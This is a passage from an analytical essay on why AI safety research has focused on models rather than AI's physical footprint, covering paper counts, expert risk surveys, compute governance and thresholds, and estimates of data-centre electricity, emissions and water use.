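| Fair allocation, for example of loans | Ethics | 883 |
| Interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model | Safety | 761 |
| Red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses | Safety | 422 |
| Alignment training | Safety | 398 |
| Labour and data work | Ethics | 58 |
| Environmental and societal impact | Ethics | 33 |
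| Scheming and deception by models | Safety | 14 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 11 |
| Biological risk | Safety | 1 |

About one paper in 2,100 was mainly about environmental and societal impact, a category that includes subjects other than the environment. This is good evidence of an omission by AI conferences in general, rather than by safety research in particular, which fits Andrus and colleagues' account of the branches of AI research. Ethics researchers usually study a system together with the people and institutions around it, so they are very unlikely to hold the disembodied view. Yet fewer than 1% of their papers were mainly about environmental or societal impact. Adding the papers on labour and on the Global South brings the total to 133, or about 3% of ethics research. Since ethics researchers mostly reject the disembodied view, it can't be the main reason they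 neglected these subjects.

Silva had no environmental category for safety papers. Silva adapted the 19 safety subjects from a research agenda by Anthropic's alignment team and from the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which Bengio and many co-authors wrote in 2025. None of the 19 concerns energy, water, minerals or wages. The original agendas may still mention these matters, but their absence from the adapted list suggests that they were not a research priority in either agenda.

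The counts are also too low in places. They leave out journals, workshops, preprints, company reports and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Companies report many of their dangerous-capability tests in system cards, which partly explains the tiny numbers at the bottom of the table. A paper on making models use less electricity would probably have been classed as general machine learning, which included work on efficiency. The labels are reasonably reliable. A second language model, from another developer, agreed with the first on whether the abstract mentioned social harm for 85% of papers.

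### Who writes with whom

Safety and ethics researchers might cover different subjects because they rarely work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences. They used two lists of keywords to label papers and authors, and found a "schism" in which 83% of collaborations were between authors with the same label.

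Roytburg and Miller's other figures are less dramatic. The best-connected 1% of authors sit on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the link is fragile. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 53%, so most of the concentration is an ordinary feature of co-authorship, in which a few people write with many others. Chains of up to five steps connect 17% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% under random labels, so the two groups are somewhat separated but not cut off. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both lists. Many of them must have known roughly what the other community worries about, so ignorance is a poor explanation for what they chose to study.

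The two studies also use different definitions of safety research. Silva checked 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety and found that only 27% met the narrower definition. Silva classed most of the rest as reliability or general machine learning. Any percentage for "the safety field" therefore depends heavily on how the field is defined.

### What 272 experts fear

Lists of the risks of AI do include its physical side. The AI Risk Repository, a database run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), pools 1,725 risks from 74 published lists and sorts most of them into 24 types. One type is environmental harm, which covers data centres' energy use and the materials in AI hardware. Other types cover the concentration of power, and inequality and unemployment.

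*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate these 24 types. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds, read one another's anonymous reasons and can revise their answers. For each risk, an expert spread 100 points across five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this once assuming no new precautions and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones.

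The five most severe risks were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Environmental harm ranked lower, but even with precautions the experts gave it a 12% chance of catastrophe, the same as dangerous capabilities and weapons. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* puts the figure without precautions at 17%, but this trade-press article gets the panel's top concern wrong, so its figure calls for some caution. If 17% is correct, the experts expected precautions to reduce the environmental risk by about five percentage points and the risk from dangerous capabilities by about ten. They may have thought pollution was harder to prevent, or the reduction may have been smaller because the environmental risk was lower to begin with.

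The two 12% figures are hard to compare because experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. 120 people judged dangerous capabilities and only 34 judged environmental harm, the fewest for any risk. People who specialise in a risk are likely to take it seriously. The scale also puts a $100 billion loss in the same top category as the end of humanity, so a researcher who cares mainly about extinction could accept every number in the study without changing their work.

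When all the experts were asked to choose the three risks that concerned them most, 27% picked weapons and cyberattacks. Concentration of power, which the study defines to include the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, came second at 24%. The panel was broader than the safety field, and only nine members said they worked at a frontier AI company, but it included many people who work on alignment and dangerous capabilities. Distribution is not among the safety subjects in Silva's count. There may be a wide gap between what people in and around the field fear and what they publish on, and that gap would be hard to explain with a theory about how they picture AI.

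### The argument from priority

Many safety researchers would say they deliberately left pollution and wages to other people. Their argument draws largely on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Roytburg and Miller describe the movement as a heavy influence on the field. Effective altruists compare problems by how much harm is at stake (severity), how few people already work on them (neglectedness) and how much difference extra work would make (tractability).

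The argument from severity starts from the fact that extinction is permanent. Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in a 2023 interview quoted by Silva that once humanity is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that a 99.9% success rate is excellent in most of AI, but when the remaining 0.1% might include an irreversible disaster, researchers have to concentrate on that 0.1%.

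A rough calculation shows why people who hold this view are hard to persuade otherwise. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected 240 million deaths, not counting anyone yet to be born. Even if the forecast is a hundred times too high, the expected toll is 2.4 million. But this calculation measures the size of the problem and doesn't measure how much one more researcher could reduce it. Someone could spend a career on extinction risk without reducing it, so the argument also depends on the problem being neglected and tractable.

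Power stations already have engineers, inspectors and climate scientists, and AI companies have a commercial reason to use less electricity for each answer because they pay for it. Very few people outside the safety field are trying to find out whether a model is deceiving its testers. Deception therefore seems more neglected than pollution if we count everyone who works on pollution. If we count only people who study AI's share of it, both topics get very little attention. The conferences in Silva's count accepted 14 papers on scheming and 33 on environmental and societal impact. Which count is better depends on whether general expertise applies to AI's case. It mostly does for the exhaust of a gas turbine, but it is less useful for working out who gains when a region gives its spare power to an AI company.

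Tractability is also a sensible reason for a particular person to study models. Someone with a doctorate in machine learning can design a better test for deception but has little to add to the design of a chimney filter. That doesn't show that the field should contain only machine learning specialists, and funders could recruit others. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their experts how tractable each risk was, so the panel's answers can't settle the question.

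Researchers could accept the priority argument in full without thinking of AI as disembodied, which makes it the most serious alternative to the causal claim. We can also test it. If researchers chose subjects by severity, the worst dangers should attract the most papers.

The four subjects that deal most directly with catastrophe (keeping control of an uncooperative model, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk) account for only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers at conferences, or 1.3%. The count is low partly because some work is kept secret, since nobody should publish a guide to making a pathogen, and partly because some appears in company reports. Navaie examined a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results and none cited an independent check of its central claim. Ten papers coded by one person are very weak evidence,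 but they are consistent with the conference count. Defenders of the priority argument can answer that interpretability would help against almost any catastrophe involving AI. That is fair, but an argument that broad no longer explains why researchers picked one subject over another.

Silva attacks the idea of severity. Citing *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* (2023), a study of the safety community by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, Silva argues that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it, and that anti-Black racism, which served to justify slavery and colonial rule, has been catastrophic. This disagreement is about whose suffering counts, and it would remain even if everyone agreed about hardware.

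### Convenience, training and money

How easy a risk is to study explains what safety researchers publish on better than how severe it is. About 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, which are scores a computer can calculate without asking anyone. Only 0.8% used evidence from systems in real use, and 0.4% audited such a system. Anyone with a few chips can download an open model and attack it the same afternoon, whereas a study of data workers' health takes permission and months of interviews. Roytburg and Miller describe a related complaint among engineers, that calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague to build into a model.

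The same preference may have shaped AI ethics. Nearly 69% of ethics papers also used automated metrics, and their most common subjects, privacy and fairness, both have mathematical definitions that a program can test. Unlike the disembodied view, convenience can therefore explain why both communities neglected mines and wages. It explains the neglect of electricity less well, because researchers can measure how much their own chips use.

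Convenience and the disembodied view probably reinforce each other. A researcher who tests only the weights because they are easy to get may, after ten years, come to think of them as the whole system, which is the kind of forgetting Brooks described. In that case the view is real but develops later, so it would keep the scope narrow without having caused the narrowing.

The simplest reading of Silva's figures is that theories of intelligence did less to narrow the field's scope than critics such as Crawford suppose. If those theories had created the narrow scope, it should have widened as they lost ground. Agent foundations, the branch of safety that includes Demski and Garrabrant's work on embedded agents, fell from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Its output rose slightly, from six papers to about eight, but the rest of the field grew much faster. Over the same period, the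 share of safety papers that mentioned social harm stayed near 11%. The newcomers mostly worked on practical problems with language models, and their scope was as narrow as the theorists'. This is a rough check, because six papers is a small baseline and the newcomers could have picked up the theorists' assumptions without reading them.

Researchers' training is a plausible cause of the narrow scope, but there is almost no data on it. Roytburg and Miller trace safety research to philosophers such as Bostrom and to a 2016 technical agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and AI ethics to critical theory and the social study of technology. One of the five problems in the 2016 agenda is "negative side effects", meaning damage that a system does while pursuing its goal, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase. A student who learns the field from that list learns to see side effects as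 results of an agent's actions, and learns nothing about the pollution from generating the agent's electricity. But neither bibliometric study recorded what researchers had studied at university, so nobody can tell from them whether chemists or geographers who join the field choose different problems.

The effect of funding is hard to separate from the effect of belief. In Silva's summary, Ahmed and colleagues describe safety researchers as a community that developed mainly outside universities, with a shared concern about catastrophe, shared methods and overlapping sources of funds. Donors who accept the priority argument will naturally support researchers who accept it too, in which case the funding results from the argument and is not a separate cause. It would be a separate cause only if researchers wanted to study the physical side of AI and could not get paid for it.

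Commercial demand probably drew safety researchers towards models. The number of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, just after chatbots became a mass product, and Silva links the growth of red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards to the arrival of chat models. Red-teaming and alignment training make up 38% of safety papers, and a company needs both before it can sell a chatbot that won't embarrass it. But these counts are not evidence that companies steered researchers away from data centres.

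The counts also don't show that safety crowded out work on present harms, a claim Roytburg and Miller call the "distraction argument". Ethics papers almost quadrupled, from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of all papers the conferences accepted. But at the seven general conferences, the ethics share had fallen to 4.2% by 2025. Distraction may matter more among ministers and journalists, whose attention is scarcer than conference space, but paper counts can't measure that.

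The remaining explanation is division of labour. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, suggests that problems rooted in market concentration or the replacement of workers may be hard to solve with guardrails on models alone, and may also need competition policy and labour protection. A safety researcher could reasonably leave those problems to lawyers and economists. But the 133 papers in six years show that hardly anyone worked on them at AI conferences. Environmental scientists and labour economists publish elsewhere, so finding out whether they have taken up the work would require counting the papers in their journals.

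### Telling the causes apart

Most of these explanations predict a field that studies models and little else, so more counts of that kind won't show which explanations are right. But each also makes at least one prediction that the others don't.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Disembodied view | Researchers name more physical harms when a question describes AI as a data centre running a model | The description makes no difference |
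| Priority | Researchers can give a rough size for the harms they left out, and would switch if the figure were much larger | They never made the comparison |
| Division of labour | Researchers can name who handles the omitted harms, and those people do handle them | Each group assumes another is doing it |
| Ease of measurement | Studies follow soon after companies publish figures on energy and water | The figures sit unused |
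| Training | Safety researchers with degrees in other subjects choose a wider range of problems | They choose the same ones |
| Funding | A new grant programme draws people who already have proposals | Hardly anybody applies |
| Company interests | Company staff choose narrower subjects than independent researchers with the same background | Their choices match |

A cheap survey experiment could test whether the disembodied view shapes what safety researchers study. A few hundred researchers would list the main risks of a new AI system. Half of them, chosen at random, would read about "a model" with certain abilities. The other half would read about the same model along with its site, its power supply, its owner and the people who labelled its data. Everyone would then rank the risks they had listed and say which they would work on. If the longer description changed both the lists and the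 choices, it would be the first direct evidence that the view affects what researchers study. If it lengthened the lists but left the choices alone, the view would affect which risks come to mind, but something else, perhaps priority, would determine which ones people study.

It would also be better to ask researchers for a number first, such as how many deaths a year data centres cause through air pollution, and then for their reasons. Those who had weighed the problem and set it aside should have a rough estimate ready. If the first question is why, even a researcher who has never thought about pollution can give the priority argument in seconds, because it is well known and reflects well on the speaker.

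## How computing hardware became a tool of AI governance

Some safety researchers work on compute governance, the study of how governments and companies could steer AI by controlling computing power. They study where AI runs, who owns the chips and how much electricity the chips use. If the omission claim means that the safety field ignored hardware, their work is the best evidence against it.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives the fullest statement of their case. Its 19 authors, including Bengio, worked at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities.

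### Why chips are easier to control than models

Sastry and colleagues start from the fact that a model is a file, which is what makes the disembodied view attractive. Thieves can steal the weights, anyone who has them can run a copy on fairly little hardware, and a regulator could never find every copy. Algorithms spread just as easily. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. They conclude that rules on how people use AI are necessary but will not prevent the worst harms, so governments also need some control over training. Chips are the easiest part of training to control, for four reasons.

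- **Detectability:** Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large building with heavy cooling and power equipment.
- **Excludability:** Whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once.
- **Quantifiability:** An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, but nobody can measure talent that way.
- **Concentrated supply:** When the paper came out, NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips. One company, TSMC, made most of the advanced ones, using machines that only ASML builds.

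The rules could also be narrow. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was a high-end AI chip for data centres, so a government could monitor those chips closely without regulating phones and games consoles.

Detection has become easier since Sastry and colleagues described AI supercomputers that drew dozens of megawatts. By September 2026 the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, had about 946 megawatts of computing equipment, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026). A site that size is hard to hide, although a satellite photograph can't show whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

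The paper's more drastic ideas include chips that stop working unless a regulator renews their licence, and chips that cannot start a large training run until several parties approve it, much as nuclear weapons have locks that need more than one person to open. The paper calls such mechanisms "highly speculative" and warns that compute governance could invade privacy and entrench authoritarian regimes.

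### Counting the operations in a training run

A training-compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Article 51* of the AI Act sets the threshold for the Act's strictest duties at 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold of 10^23, which helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose.

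For many language models, a simple formula gives the approximate number of operations:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

- C is the training compute, in operations.
- P is the number of parameters, which are mostly the model's weights.
- D is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in the training data, counting repeats.

The six is roughly the number of operations the chips do per parameter for each training token. They do about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

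Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.84 × 10^25, which is below the threshold, to 1.56 × 10^25.

The company can also calculate the number of training operations from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. NVIDIA's H100 chip has a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 of them would train this model in about 28 days.

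The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". In its examples, a model with 600 million parameters exceeds the threshold of 10^23 operations while one with 3.8 billion does not, because the smaller model trained on eleven times as much text. Specialised models can also be very capable with little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10^23 operations. Better algorithms also reduce the compute that a given ability requires, so a model below a fixed threshold can do more each year.

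The counting rules also let a company leave out the compute used to train a large "parent" model when a smaller model learns from it, so the smaller model's total may omit much of the compute that produced its abilities. Hacker and colleagues add that a compute threshold can exclude a small model that critical infrastructure depends on and include a huge one that hardly anyone uses.

Training compute is still a reasonable first filter for deciding which models to examine. A company can easily estimate it before training ends, when there is no finished model to test. A compute threshold works badly only if regulators treat it as a measure of danger rather than a reason to look more closely.

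The EU does not appear to have revised its threshold, although the Act requires the Commission to amend it when technical progress makes that necessary. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that the Commission had not committed to one, and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. The EU did amend other parts of the Act that year, but in September Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25. The threshold now matters more because on 2 August the Commission gained the power to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

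### Export controls, reporting and the 2026 calls to slow down

The most forceful use of compute governance so far came from national security officials. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of the most important AI chips to Chinese organisations and restricted the equipment and software for making advanced chips, then updated the rules a year later. Sastry and colleagues describe attempts to get round the rules by smuggling chips, buying uncontrolled ones or renting computers abroad. They also point out that export controls block harmless research as well as dangerous research, because the controls depend on who the buyer is, and that the controls give China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain.

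Reporting rules are milder. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Trump later revoked, required US companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. A more ambitious proposal is an international registry that would track each advanced chip from factory to data centre.

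Interest in slowing AI down revived in 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. He wanted outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026). In November, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that governments be able to block risky training. A government can't block a training run it doesn't know about, so such a rule would probably need some of the reporting that compute governance researchers had already designed.

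Two years earlier, Sastry and colleagues had considered slowing AI by limiting the chip supply. A government could cap how many AI chips manufacturers make each year. Or it could run a "compute reserve", buying most of the leading chips at market prices and releasing them gradually, perhaps after a safety review every six months. Both would probably make computing more expensive, and a reserve would give great power to whoever ran it.

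### Chips and power as limits on progress

Forecasters also watch hardware closely. According to Epoch AI's data, which Sastry and colleagues use, the compute used for notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, while the computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Companies made up the difference by spending more and linking more chips together, so progress could slow if money, chips or electricity ran short. Chip production is hard to speed up because a new factory takes years and billions of dollars to build.

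Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

In these forecasts, as in the EU's Code of Practice, electricity matters because it affects how soon more capable models will arrive. Knowing who lives beside the power station would not make the forecasts more accurate.

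### What researchers ask about a data centre

Compute governance requires detailed records of hardware, and most of those records would also help someone who was studying pollution or fairness.

| Measure | What the government needs to know | What else the records could help show |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | How many operations went into a model | Roughly how much electricity the training used |
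| Export controls | Who receives the chips | Which countries go without |
| Chip registry | Where each chip is and who owns it | Which towns have the most computing nearby |
| Production cap or reserve | How many chips reach the market | How much new demand for power will follow |

A standard machine with eight H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so the 10,000 chips in the earlier example would use at most about 8,600 megawatt-hours in 28 days, not counting cooling. That is nearly seven times the estimate for GPT-3. The company would need its chip-hours to estimate its electricity use. The number of operations is not enough, because the Commission counts all operations equally, even though less precise arithmetic usually takes less energy.

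Sastry and colleagues write that reports on compute could help people assess AI's environmental impact and weigh it against the benefits, but they spend only a few sentences on this use. When they discuss building data centres in poorer countries, they mention that those countries may be unable to supply the water, but not that people living nearby may lose water. They mention in a footnote that companies outsource much data labelling to developing countries because wages are lower. When they discuss capping chip production, they consider prices, profits and investment, but not the electricity a cap would save.

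They treat access to compute much more fully, devoting a subsection to it and suggesting, for example, reserving some computing capacity for poorer countries at subsidised prices. They also worry throughout about concentrated power. So this part of the safety field did ask who gets to use the chips, but paid little attention to who bears the burden of running them.

Through compute governance, the safety field paid attention to hardware and to some questions of distribution. It is still fairly accurate to say that the field left out pollution, water, mining and the treatment of workers.

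The effect on the causal claim is less clear. Sastry and colleagues plainly treat AI as physical, yet they say little about emissions, which suggests that attention to hardware does not by itself lead researchers to study environmental harm. But they kept part of the disembodied view. In their work, hardware is a means of controlling dangers that come mostly from the model, so a cluster of chips matters because of what someone might train or run on it.

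They also give a reason for a narrow scope that is unrelated to how anyone pictures AI. Controlling chips in advance is a blunt method that can itself do damage, so they recommend compute controls only for harms too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. Governments can usually deal with a polluting power station through permits, taxes and fines. This is a good argument against rationing chips to clean the air, but a much weaker one against adding a line about electricity to a report companies already have to file.

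*Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that companies disclose the energy used in any training run above 10^23 operations, a threshold GPT-3 would have exceeded. It also proposes that services handling more than 10 million queries a day report their electricity use and emissions every quarter. The European Commission uses the same training threshold to identify general-purpose models, so many of the companies the training rule would cover in Europe already have to estimate their compute.

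For now, the environmental rules mostly apply to buildings and countries, not to models. *The Fallacy of Sustainable Generative AI* (2026) examines the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, under which each data centre reports its own energy use. Viet Nam requires new data centres to have a power usage effectiveness below 1.4, which means cooling and other overheads must add less than 40% to the electricity the computers use. According to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), 36 countries have some framework on AI's environmental impact, but only six of these frameworks have legal force.

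A data centre in the EU can thus come under two counts, one of the operations used to train each large model and one of the electricity the whole site consumes. The site's total doesn't show how much electricity went into any one model, but energy disclosure for each training run would. The number of operations doesn't show which town a model was trained in. Filling that gap would take something closer to the local impact audit that *Beyond PUE* (2026) proposes, because a town needs to know how a particular building affects its air, water and power supply.

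## What AI consumes and emits, and how large the harm is

The priority argument assumes that pollution, water use and mining are smaller dangers than the ones safety researchers study. Checking this requires figures, but the published figures differ widely, often because researchers count different things.

### Electricity, and AI's share of it

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, produces the most widely used figures. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026, reports that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). That was about 1.7% of the 28,600 terawatt-hours the whole world used that year, a total reported in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust*.

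In April the IEA expected data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. By November it had raised its projection to roughly 1,000 in its annual World Energy Outlook, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That projection comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario. Evans (2026) explains in *IEA* that this scenario includes policies governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but excludes pledges not backed by firm policy.

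Data centres also stream films, store photographs and process bank payments, so the IEA tracks AI-focused data centres separately. Their electricity use grew by 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres, and the agency expects it to triple by 2030. In the April projection, electricity use by all data centres grows by 465 terawatt-hours between 2025 and 2030. If AI-focused centres triple their use and the others don't reduce theirs, AI-focused centres used at most about 230 terawatt-hours in 2025, a little under half the total. In 2030 they could use at most about 700, or just under three quarters.

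Even this upper limit is rough, because ordinary data centres run some AI and AI-focused ones also do other work. Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre note in *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data and artificial intelligence* (2026) that estimates of AI's share vary widely. Companies publish little about how much energy each kind of task uses, and researchers define AI in different ways.

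The other main source of totals is UNU-INWEH's *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (2026), from the United Nations University's institute for water, environment and health. It estimates that data centres used 448 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and will use 945 in 2030. Its press release, UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), warns that "AI's water use" will match the basic household needs of 1.3 billion people by 2030. But the water figure covers all data centres, including those used for other purposes, such as streaming films.

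### From electricity to carbon dioxide

Operational emissions come from generating the electricity that a data centre uses. Embodied emissions come from making the equipment, including mining, manufacturing and transport. Rottenberg and colleagues cite a review that attributes about 70% of the emissions from all information technology to operation and 30% to making the equipment. The operational share is probably higher for AI chips that run day and night than for phones, though a cleaner power supply lowers that share.

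To estimate operational emissions, researchers multiply the electricity used by its carbon intensity, the grams of carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour. Training the language model OPT took less electricity than training BLOOM, a model of almost the same size (324 megawatt-hours compared with 433), but caused more emissions (76 tonnes compared with 30), because the electricity for OPT had four times the carbon intensity.

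Both the average and the marginal emissions intensity of a grid are defensible measures. If a grid gets half its power from wind and half from gas plants that emit 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, its average intensity is about 200 grams. But if the wind farms already produce all they can, a new data centre makes the gas plants burn more, so its marginal intensity is 400 grams. The marginal figure is the right one for judging what the new data centre changes, but it is harder to know because extra demand may also lead a developer to build another wind farm.

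Location-based accounting calculates emissions from the actual power supply at the place and time of the computing. Companies often use market-based accounting instead, which lets them subtract the renewable power they have bought, even if a wind farm elsewhere produced it. Rottenberg and colleagues cite criticism that data centres' true emissions could be much higher than companies report.

In April, the IEA projected that data-centre emissions would double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or about 2% of emissions from electricity generation. That implies roughly 175 million tonnes now. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the November outlook projects a 70% rise by 2030. That would bring emissions to about 300 million tonnes.

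The United Nations University gives 399 million tonnes for the same year, from slightly less electricity. The difference comes mostly from carbon intensity, which works out at 422 grams per kilowatt-hour in the university's total. Its estimate for one AI-generated image, printed in the Mail & Guardian, is 1.22 grams for 2.9 watt-hours, almost exactly the same intensity. The university therefore seems to have applied one world average to everything.

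The IEA instead looks at each region's power supply. Kitson reports that the agency expects gas to provide about 60% of the electricity for large American data centres in 2030 and coal nearly half of the supply for AI data centres in China, while renewables meet about 70% of demand in the European Union. This method is better for a world total, but it doesn't give the marginal effect of a particular data centre, which in the United States may well be a new gas plant. The agency expects data centres to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas generation on their own sites by 2030, mostly in the United States.

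### Water, minerals and discarded hardware

Data centres use water directly when their cooling systems evaporate it, and indirectly through the power stations and chip factories that supply them. Withdrawal is all the water taken from a source, and consumption is the part that isn't returned. According to IEA figures that Rottenberg and colleagues cite, data centres withdrew about 5,500 billion litres in 2023 but consumed about 560 billion, so the total differs about tenfold depending on which is measured.

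The IEA expected water consumption to reach 1,200 billion litres in 2030. The United Nations University puts the water footprint for that year at 9,300 billion, nearly eight times as much, probably because it counts much more of the water used to generate each kilowatt-hour. It calculates that switching from coal to bioenergy increases the water footprint of electricity more than thirtyfold, presumably because fuel crops need water. This is a legitimate way to count, but most of those 9,300 billion litres would never pass through a data centre, and the comparison with household needs makes it easy to assume that they would.

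Switching to bioenergy cuts the carbon footprint by 70% but multiplies the land footprint a hundredfold, so a company that reports only carbon can look greener while using far more land and water. World totals also don't show where water is scarce. Consumers Association of Penang's *AI is Threatening Natural Resources for Billions, UN Scientists Warn* quotes Kaveh Madani, who led the university's study, as saying that AI "will not simply 'run out' of water or electricity worldwide", but that badly planned data centres could worsen existing local shortages.

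| Resource or emission | Recent estimate | Projection for 2030 | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 448–485 terawatt-hours (2025) | 945–1,000 terawatt-hours | All data centres |
| Carbon dioxide | About 175 million tonnes | About 300 million tonnes (IEA basis); 399 million (UNU-INWEH) | Electricity for all data centres |
| Water consumption | 560 billion litres (2023) | 1,200 billion litres | All data centres, direct and indirect |
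| Water footprint | | 9,300 billion litres | Electricity for all data centres, counted more broadly |
| Land | | 14,500 square kilometres | Electricity for all data centres |
| Discarded hardware | | Up to 2.5 million tonnes a year | AI infrastructure |

The table omits minerals because a total in tonnes would mean little. Servers contain large amounts of copper and tiny amounts of gold and tantalum, and the damage per tonne differs greatly among these metals. The European Commission's method for life-cycle studies has 16 measures of environmental harm, including acidification and fine particles. Rottenberg and colleagues explain that most studies of computing concentrate on greenhouse gases because manufacturers disclose too little about the other harms.

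### One prompt and a year of prompts

The United Nations University estimates that ChatGPT answers about 2.5 billion prompts a day and uses about 383 gigawatt-hours a year to do so. That is 0.42 watt-hours per prompt. Sam Altman gave a similar figure, 0.34, in a June 2025 blog post, though he didn't say how OpenAI had measured it. The sum runs like this:

- 0.42 watt-hours × 2.5 billion prompts = 1.05 gigawatt-hours a day
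- 1.05 gigawatt-hours × 365 days = 383 gigawatt-hours a year

Ten AI prompts a day use about 1.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. Generating that electricity emits roughly 0.65 kilograms of carbon dioxide at the world-average carbon intensity, which adds around 1/7,000 to the average person's yearly carbon footprint of about 4.7 tonnes.

Together, all 2.5 billion daily prompts use less than a thousandth of the electricity that data centres use. They draw about 44 megawatts on average, less than a twentieth of the capacity of Colossus 2. On these figures, ordinary chat uses far too little electricity to explain the build-out.

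Training accounts for some of the rest, but the university estimates that running finished models takes 80 to 90% of the energy AI uses. Other companies' products and heavier tasks also contribute. The IEA says that making videos, working through long chains of reasoning and acting as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. If 1% of ChatGPT's prompts took a thousand times the usual amount, those alone would need about 3,800 gigawatt-hours a year, ten times the original total. An average for simple prompts therefore understates AI's overall energy use, increasingly so as people hand more work to agents.

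Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. If companies built them all and ran them at full power all year, they would use about 440 terawatt-hours, close to what all the world's data centres used in 2025. Companies will probably cancel some, and the others won't always run at full power. But the industry can still add as much electricity demand as a large country, even if a single prompt uses a trivial amount.

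### What companies do not publish

With GPT-4, OpenAI stopped publishing the figures used to estimate training energy, and outsiders disagree about how much electricity the model's training took. Rottenberg and colleagues use an estimate of 7.2 gigawatt-hours, while the United Nations University gives 50 to 70, roughly seven to ten times as much. GPT-5 is harder still to study because it sends each question to one of several models, and users can't see how large that model is.

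The computer scientist Sasha Luccioni and colleagues studied this lack of disclosure in *Misinformation by Omission* (2025). They found that 84% of language-model use on one large platform went to models whose makers had disclosed nothing about environmental impact. They also traced the popular claim that a ChatGPT question takes ten times as much energy as a Google search to a remark by John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no connection with OpenAI.

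Secrecy can therefore make AI look worse than it is, not only better. It also weakens one defence of the safety field's scope, that researchers can reasonably set aside a harm if it is small. They need a figure to show that it is small, and for most leading models only the company that developed the model has one.

### The case that the alarm is exaggerated

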